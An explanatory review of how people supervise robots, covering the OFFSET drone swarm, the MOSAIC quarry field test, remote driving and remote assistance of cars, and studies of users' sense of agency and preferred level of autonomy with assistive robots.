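IHMC's operator spent up to half an hour on one robot, but the commander of a swarm cannot give each robot nearly that much attention. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can supervise such a swarm. The paper studies a team in DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET), which sent ground robots and drones into mock towns at US Army training sites. The vehicles had to gather information, find a target and secure it, while simulated enemies and explosives put some of them out of action.

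The commander was in a closed room and could not see the vehicles directly. A virtual-reality headset showed the town as a model that the commander could turn and enlarge. The commands were plays, which the commander could adjust slightly, according to Adams in engineers.scot (2024).

A mission went roughly as follows:

1. Before the mission, the team wrote a plan in several phases and tested it in a simulator.
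2. The commander loaded the plan and started the first phase, usually a survey of the buildings. The plan kept groups of drones in separate areas to reduce the risk of collisions.
3. As reports came in, the commander added new orders, such as selecting a building and asking for a survey of it.
4. Software called the dispatcher chose suitable vehicles near the building. The commander could instead name a group or a single vehicle.
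5. The vehicles planned their own routes. Drones flew back by themselves when they had finished or when an enemy had disabled them.

This interface combined plays with individual control, as in RoboFlag. Choosing a tactic and every vehicle by hand gave more control but took longer.

In the main shifts of the final exercise, from 14 to 17 November 2021, there were between 81 and 93 physical vehicles and between 30 and 125 simulated ones. The interface treated both kinds in the same way. One commander had more than 100 vehicles in these shifts only if the simulated ones are counted. Counting them is reasonable when measuring the work of giving commands, but simulated drones do not add physical work such as changing batteries.

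The team used its largest physical swarm, 140 vehicles, on the afternoon of 18 November. Two commanders shared the work that day, and the researchers recorded no workload results for the shift.

The researchers estimated workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. They classed 3.2 percent of the 12,181 estimates as overload, or about 32 minutes out of nearly 17 hours, although the commanders crossed the overload threshold often. Brief peaks can still matter if they come when several vehicles need help at once.

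A commander in virtual reality does much of the work by looking, but the researchers could not measure visual workload directly because the headset left no room for an eye tracker. They used an average from a model of another supervisory task instead, so their estimate could not rise when the scene became crowded. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, and they replaced its missing readings with random values based on the good ones. The figure of 3.2 percent is therefore only a rough indication that these commanders were not overloaded most of the time.

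The only two operators had both helped to develop the system since 2017 and normally used the interface for three to eight hours a week, so their results show what experts could do. A new commander might take much longer to notice that a tactic had failed, or might not know which vehicles the dispatcher was likely to choose.

"One human" also counts only the person in command. Other people watched for safety hazards, changed drone batteries and set up the vehicles. When enemies disabled large numbers of drones, someone had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive them. A fire service that based its staffing on the number of commanders would greatly underestimate how many people it needed.

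The kind of vehicle may also have helped. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that the earlier studies in which workload rose with the number of robots had concentrated on ground vehicles, and that drones face fewer physical barriers. Drones made up 71 of the 81 physical vehicles in one of the main shifts. They could cross the town above the rooftops, but had to avoid trees and power lines when descending to inspect a building.

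Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* suggests delivery drones as a possible use, since a company would want one person to be responsible for many of them. But Perkins and colleagues write that working systems rarely reach the scale of OFFSET and that the usual ratio is still one robot per person, or fewer. Their source for that ratio dates from 2005, so it is a poor guide to current practice.

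### Four robots in a quarry

*MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter et al., 2026) describes a more recent system for a smaller team, and its field test shows much more clearly how an operator spends time. The test simulated a search for resources on the Moon and took place in a Swiss quarry in winter. The operator could control the robots at three levels.

| Level | What the operator gives | What the robots decide |
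|---|---|---|
| Driver | Movements of a robot's body or arm | Almost nothing, though a robot may refuse to walk into an obstacle |
| Task | Changes to one robot's actions, such as a new position to reach | How to move there and carry out the action |
| Mission | Points of interest and priorities for the whole team | Which point each robot takes next, and how |

At the mission level, each robot estimated the value of the available points, considering its own abilities and the other robots' plans. The aim was to keep robots at this level as much as possible and let the operator step in at a lower level.

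The team had five robots, but water damaged one earlier in the campaign. It was the only one that could detect rocks automatically, so the operator had to mark points of interest by hand during the final 40-minute mission. A software and network problem also initially kept a second robot, Spot, from running its autonomous program. The operator used Spot as a moving camera to help guide another robot, which would have been impossible if the operator could control Spot only at the mission level.

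The remaining four robots covered 758 square metres. Oberacker and colleagues report that the team completed 82.3 percent of its tasks, but this figure counts only attempted measurements, of which 14 out of 17 succeeded. Successful measurements were not always useful. One robot's scanner worked, but wet soil made its results almost meaningless. Of 32 targets in the quarry, the team identified 18 and took relevant scientific measurements of seven.

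The operator was busy for 78.2 percent of the mission:

- 31.4 percent went on direct control, mostly of Spot and of a robot that needed precise positioning for its instruments;
- 27.3 percent went on monitoring, which included marking points of interest;
- 19.5 percent went on troubleshooting.

The paper also gives an "autonomy ratio" of 86 percent, which is 1 minus the attention demand defined by Olsen and Goodrich. An attention demand of 14 percent implies a fan-out of 1/0.14, or about seven robots. But this calculation counts only direct control and troubleshooting as interaction. With monitoring included, four robots took up 78.2 percent of the operator's time, or about 19.6 percent each. At that rate, one operator could handle only about five robots, with no time left to rest or think.

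Another weakness of the autonomy ratio is that it counts a robot as autonomous while it is planning, even if it is standing still. A designer could therefore improve the ratio by making the robots plan for longer. The robots spent 52 percent of the mission idle or planning, but that figure is partly an error, because the software recorded one robot as planning while it was taking measurements. Without that robot, the figure is 37.8 percent, which is still high for a team that appears almost self-sufficient when judged by the ratio.

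The phrase "one operator" again leaves out some of the people involved. Scientists at a second workstation examined the data and chose the exact spots to measure, and the operator then adjusted the robot's arm. The scientists could judge which part of a rock was interesting, and the operator knew what the arm could reach. This division of labour seems sensible, but the test therefore does not show how one person would have managed alone.

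Oberacker and colleagues recommend adding a person who does only direct control, because it is hard to make precise movements while watching for problems elsewhere. They also suggest an ordered list of the jobs waiting for the operator. Their goal is for two or three operators to handle about ten robots, or three to five robots each. The field test supports roughly that number, which is lower than the autonomy ratio alone would suggest.

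All these figures come from one mission on a site of about 60 by 40 metres, and breakdowns affected much of the operator's work. The operator would probably have spent less time monitoring if the rock detector had worked. In a longer mission, however, batteries would have run down and small errors in the robots' positions would have built up. The test is most useful as a record of how an operator can spend time when robots break down, because researchers in a laboratory would probably have replaced the broken robot and started again.

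### Driving a car from a distance or advising it

MOSAIC's driver level resembles remote driving, a form of teleoperation in which a person steers, accelerates and brakes a car with no driver inside. Its task level resembles remote assistance, in which the car controls its own movements but requests help with a decision. A remote operator might confirm that a road is closed or draw a path around a parked lorry, and the car then determines how to follow that path safely.

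The second method is an old idea in robotics. Johnson and colleagues describe a 2001 thesis by Fong in which a robot that was unsure about an obstacle sent the user a picture and asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether it could drive through. If the user didn't answer in time, the robot decided for itself.

Delay affects the two methods differently. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 7 metres in half a second, the minimum delay in the humanoid contest. If engineers allow delay to add no more than 2 metres to the stopping distance, the top speed is

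2 metres / 0.5 seconds = 4 metres per second,

or about 14 kilometres per hour. Halving the delay doubles the speed to 29. A remote driver therefore needs a fast link for the whole journey, and the car must be able to stop safely by itself if the link fails. A remote assistant can answer half a second late with little effect, provided that the car has already slowed down or stopped in a safe place.

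A car that keeps control can still act on a wrong answer from an assistant. If the assistant draws a path too close to a cyclist, the car can reject it. But if the car asks whether a damaged traffic light is green and the assistant looks at the wrong light, the car may have no way to detect the mistake, because it could not read the light itself. Even to give a one-word answer, the assistant needs to understand the junction clearly, including which lane the car is in.

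The number of staff needed depends on how often cars need help and for how long. A remote driver can drive only one car at a time, but does not have to drive the same car all day. For example, the driver might deliver empty rental cars to customers, who then drive themselves. If each car needs five minutes of remote driving per hour, one person could in principle serve 12 cars.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 driverless cars each ask for help once an hour, and that an answer takes 30 seconds on average. The requests add up to 50 minutes of work per hour, so one assistant could answer them all. But if they arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 150 seconds with one assistant and about 6 seconds with two. A company that reported only its number of cars per assistant would leave out how long passengers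 and other road users had to wait.

Requests may also arrive together. If a power cut turned off the traffic lights across a district and 40 of the cars requested help at once, two assistants would need ten minutes to answer them all. The last cars to get an answer might meanwhile be blocking a junction that a fire engine needed to cross. Better software for handling dead traffic lights, or a way for an assistant to give one instruction to all the cars at a junction, would help more than a faster link.

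## Studies of how much control people want

A company can choose between remote driving and remote assistance by comparing delays and staffing. Someone who eats and drinks with the help of a robotic arm may also care whether its movements feel like her own, and may refuse a system that works well if they don't.

### The feeling of causing what happens

Sense of agency is the feeling of causing what happens through one's own actions. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) draws on a leading account of it, the comparator model. In this model, people compare what they expected an action to do with what happened, and a noticeable mismatch weakens the feeling. Someone who pushes a joystick left and sees the arm move forward will feel less in control, even if the arm reaches the cup they wanted.

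Researchers can ask people how much in control they felt, or measure it indirectly. The delay between a voluntary action and its result seems shorter than the same delay after an involuntary movement, an effect called intentional binding. Berberian and colleagues used this effect in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012). According to the review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, participants in a flight simulator changed an aircraft's course to avoid a conflict, then estimated the delay between pressing a key and seeing the result. Their estimates grew longer as the simulator automated more steps, which suggests that they felt less in control.

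Automation can also strengthen people's sense of agency, the feeling that they are in control. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) asked people to follow a moving target with a joystick-controlled cursor. Their sense of agency rose with the level of automation and began to fall only above 90 percent automation. Automation probably helped because it moved the cursor where people were already trying to move it. According to *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (2025), some researchers think this benefit may disappear when people already feel firmly in control without it.

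### A robotic arm with a dial

Collier and colleagues asked 24 people to guide a robotic arm to a small can, with the blending rule described earlier. The robot's share of control affected only the arm's direction. The joystick set the speed, so the arm stayed still unless the person moved it. Each person tried five levels of assistance, from none to full, without knowing which was which, and rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

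People's sense of agency fell as the robot's share of control rose. Most of the drop came in the middle of the range, with no significant difference between shares of 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1. The robot arm also took shorter paths with more assistance, and people tended to feel less agency when the path was shorter (a correlation of 0.52).

The shorter paths were to be expected, because the robot knew which object to approach and always steered straight towards it. In a cluttered kitchen, it would have to guess which object the person wanted. The correlation also combines all five levels of assistance. More assistance both shortened the path and weakened people's sense of agency, so the two would be correlated even if path length had no effect on how people felt.

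Collier and colleagues suggest tracking the sense of agency during a task by measuring the angle between the person's command and the arm's actual movement. Suppose the person pushes straight ahead and the robot's command is 40 degrees to the left at the same speed. With equal shares of control, the arm moves 20 degrees to the left of the person's push. If both commands are straight ahead, the angle is zero at any level of assistance. Larger angles tended to go with lower ratings, as the comparator model predicts. A robot that correctly predicts the person's goal might therefore take a large share of control without weakening their sense of agency much.

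Participants then used a dial to choose their own level of assistance while grasping a bottle or a golf ball. In 53.6 percent of the 192 trials, the average setting was at or near 0.5, but the dial also started there, and in two-thirds of trials participants did not change it during the task. They may have liked sharing control equally, or they may not have wanted to adjust a dial while steering an arm. Settings near full assistance were about four times as common as settings with no assistance (20.3 against 4.7 percent), so a weaker sense of agency did not always stop people from choosing more help.

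### Who programs the robot

A robot can act independently and still follow its user's instructions. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people care about the difference between a robot's autonomy and their own control over it. The researchers surveyed 21 people at an American university, 18 of them women and all aged 18 to 34. Participants watched a 90-second video of a household robot and read descriptions of four versions of it. One was fully autonomous, one learned chores from the user's demonstrations, one was operated remotely by a professional, and one was operated remotely by the user.

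Participants answered six questions about the agency they would feel with each robot. The table shows the averages that the researchers' statistical model predicts for people who did not mention trusting a third party. (The 1.4 follows from the model's published coefficients.)

| Predicted sense of agency, from 1 to 5 | User in charge | Third party in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steers the robot | 3.4 | 1.4 |
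| The robot acts by itself | 2.5, using what the user taught it | 1.5, using the manufacturer's program |

Autonomy lowers the rating by 0.9 points when the user is in charge but makes almost no difference when a third party is. Involving a third party lowers the rating more than autonomy does, so a robot's independence and its user's loss of control are at least partly separate. The predicted rating for the professionally operated robot rises to 2.6 for someone who trusts third parties.

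However, users could use a controller to take over the robot they had taught, while the description of the fully autonomous robot mentioned no controller and said that it might start chores without being asked. The autonomous robot's lower rating may therefore partly reflect the lack of a way to step in. A fairer test would give both robots the same controller.

Participants also ranked the four robots for eight household tasks, two of which Yang and colleagues dropped because they had confused people. For watering plants and fetching the post, the fully autonomous robot and the one the user had taught were the most popular. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medicine after surgery, the robot that users controlled remotely was overwhelmingly the first choice, and the fully autonomous robot came last.

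Risk did not explain every choice. For feeding a dog or playing a board game with a sick mother, people most often ranked controlling the robot themselves first but disagreed about the next best option. Some wanted another human involved, and one compared the professional operator to a pet sitter. Those who distrusted outside operators preferred the robot they had taught. Playing a board game carries little risk, so the answers about it seem to depend partly on who people thought should keep the mother company.

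### An appointment and a plate of biscuits

In *How does peoples' perception of control depend on the criticality*, Chanseau, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2019) asked 50 people to do four tasks with a robot called Sunflower in a house equipped for research at the University of Hertfordshire. People did each task once with the robot making the decisions and once making the decisions themselves. Afterwards, they said which version they preferred and rated the task's criticality, meaning how important it was to do it safely, correctly and carefully.

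| Task | Median criticality, from 1 to 5 | Preferred to decide | Preferred the robot to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a doctor's appointment | 4 | 84% | 12% |
| Building a Lego figure | 3 | 78% | 20% |
| Dancing | 2.5 | 48% | 26% |
| Carrying biscuits | 4 | 18% | 78% |

(One passage in the paper reverses the biscuit figures, but the detailed results, abstract and discussion all support the version shown here.)

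People felt more in control when they made the decisions, even in the biscuit task, where most preferred not to make them. The researchers had expected people to want more control over more critical tasks, but found no significant correlation between criticality ratings and preferences. For example, the appointment and biscuit tasks had the same median criticality rating, but people's preferences for control were opposite.

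In her doctoral thesis, *How People's Perception on Degree of Control Influences Human-Robot Interaction*, Chanseau (2019) concludes that people want to give instructions for mental tasks but prefer a robot to do critical physical tasks by itself. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one critical task of each kind. She also reports that people found the autonomous robot faster and smoother than one that needed continuous instructions, which may better explain their preferences.

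People had to guide the robot carrying the biscuits by saying "go", "left", "right" and "stop". A hidden experimenter passed on the commands, which caused delays, and the navigation software sometimes turned the robot left before taking it right. Those commands were too detailed for a robot that could find the living room by itself. One participant had wanted the biscuits on a different table, and a command naming the table would have let him choose it without steering the robot.

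The appointment involved a different kind of decision. The robot took the first free slot in the person's calendar, but a slot that looks free may not be. Some participants said they felt infantilised. Better navigation would make people even less keen to steer the robot in the biscuit task, but it would not help the robot identify which afternoon someone wanted to keep free.

### Believing that a robot is autonomous

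In a 2025 experiment in the same house, described in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues changed only what people believed about a robot's autonomy. They told 16 people that a humanoid robot called Pepper was autonomous and 17 that a person was controlling it. In fact, an operator controlled it for both groups. Pepper asked participants to show identification, put out food and water for a cat, play Sudoku and dance.

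People who thought Pepper was autonomous rated it more sincere, with an average of 6.36 against 5.16 (p = 0.038). The groups did not differ significantly in how capable, reliable or ethical they found it, or in their ratings of its warmth, its competence and the discomfort it caused. They also did not differ significantly in whether they carried out its requests or asked for help with the Sudoku.

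The sincerity result is weak evidence. If the seven rating scales were independent, there would be about a 30 percent chance of at least one such result even if the belief had no effect. The null results are also uncertain because the groups were small. For example, 81 percent of the "autonomous" group filled the bowl, compared with 65 percent of the "remote control" group. That gap was not statistically significant, but it could matter in practice.

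The group who believed Pepper was remotely controlled was also more conscientious, and watched an experimenter adjust the robot before each task. Participants may have complied simply because they were in an experiment. Neither group could control Pepper, so the study shows little about how much control people want. It suggests that describing a robot as autonomous may have little effect on trust when its behaviour stays the same.

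### When the better system is not the favourite

People who need a robotic arm do not always choose the one that performs best. *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared joystick control with a system in which the user steered the arm close to an object and then tapped a screen to have the arm finish the movement. Twelve wheelchair users used both methods to get a drink and make popcorn.

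Shared control was generally faster and more successful than the joystick alone. People opened a cabinet in over 90 percent of attempts with shared control and 39 percent with the joystick. With shared control, median workload fell from 40.4 to 22.5 in the drinking task and from 50.4 to 24.6 in the popcorn task. Even so, six people preferred shared control, five preferred the joystick and one had no preference. Everyone used the joystick last, so practice should have improved the joystick results.

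Those who chose the joystick liked its flexibility and the feeling of control, and several enjoyed trying to beat the automated system. Some found the joystick more reliable when the software failed to find a path. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study by D.-J. Kim and co-workers in which people with spinal cord injuries were more satisfied with manual control of an assistive arm, though full autonomy took less effort.

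People are more likely to prefer the level of autonomy they perform best with when manual control is very difficult. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 30 healthy adults used their eyes and brain signals to direct robots in a simulated kitchen. Participants generally preferred full automation, which only required them to choose food and drink and significantly reduced their workload. The level of autonomy had a barely significant overall effect on positive feelings of agency, and no two levels differed significantly. The researchers had assigned everyone's meal, so automation did not take away any personal choice.

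These studies measured preferences under different conditions. Yang and colleagues' participants only imagined using their robots. Someone recovering from surgery might choose to steer a robot to her medicine, then change her mind after failing three times to open the cabinet. The wheelchair users had real experience, but only over two visits. One said automation would become more attractive once the novelty of manual control wore off, while others found the joystick easier with practice.

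People without impairments may also compare the robot with using their own hands, while for many disabled people the alternative is a caregiver. Nine of the 12 wheelchair users said they would try the arm before asking a caregiver for help. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024) describes home interviews in which people wanted time without a caregiver but wanted to stay in control of any robot. An arm that moves by itself could make them less dependent on other people but reduce their control over the arm.

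Like healthy volunteers, people with limited arm movement want some control. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), they rated their ideal level of automation from 0 to 10. The most common answer was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels. Part of this reluctance may come from unreliable robots. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) notes that people tend to reject autonomous systems that make more errors. More reliable robots could reduce the reluctance, but people who enjoy steering might still want control.

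### Whose risk it is

In personal assistance, there is a strong case for following the user's preference. She lives with the robot every day, and if steering takes an extra minute, it is mostly her minute. A robot she dislikes may also sit unused. Suppose that an autonomous arm succeeds at 95 percent of tasks but she uses it for only 40 of the 100 she has each week, while an arm she steers succeeds at 80 percent and she uses it for 90. The autonomous arm completes 38 tasks and the steered one 72. (These figures are invented.)

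However, a preference formed in one afternoon should not settle the choice of method permanently. The user could try both methods at home for several weeks and keep the option to switch, perhaps steering when she feels well and using automation when she is tired.

When other people bear the risk, the case is stronger for choosing the control method that performs best over the one the operator prefers. Neither a pedestrian nor the child with allergies gains anything from the operator's sense of mastery. If a parent controlling the robot remotely made a dangerous mistake with three snacks out of 100, and the robot on its own made one, following the parent's preference for remote control would triple the child's risk.

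But performance has to include rare failures, which short tests often miss. A robot that prepared 100 snacks without a mistake could still have an error rate of up to about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Yang and colleagues' participants had no information about the robot's error rate, so it was reasonable for them to want to control the task themselves.

Some designs can satisfy both concerns. A wheelchair user can choose her own route and speed through a crowded corridor while the chair brakes to avoid hitting anyone. She may be annoyed when it brakes for a friend walking close beside her, but a designer could let her reduce the distance at which it reacts without letting her turn off automatic braking.
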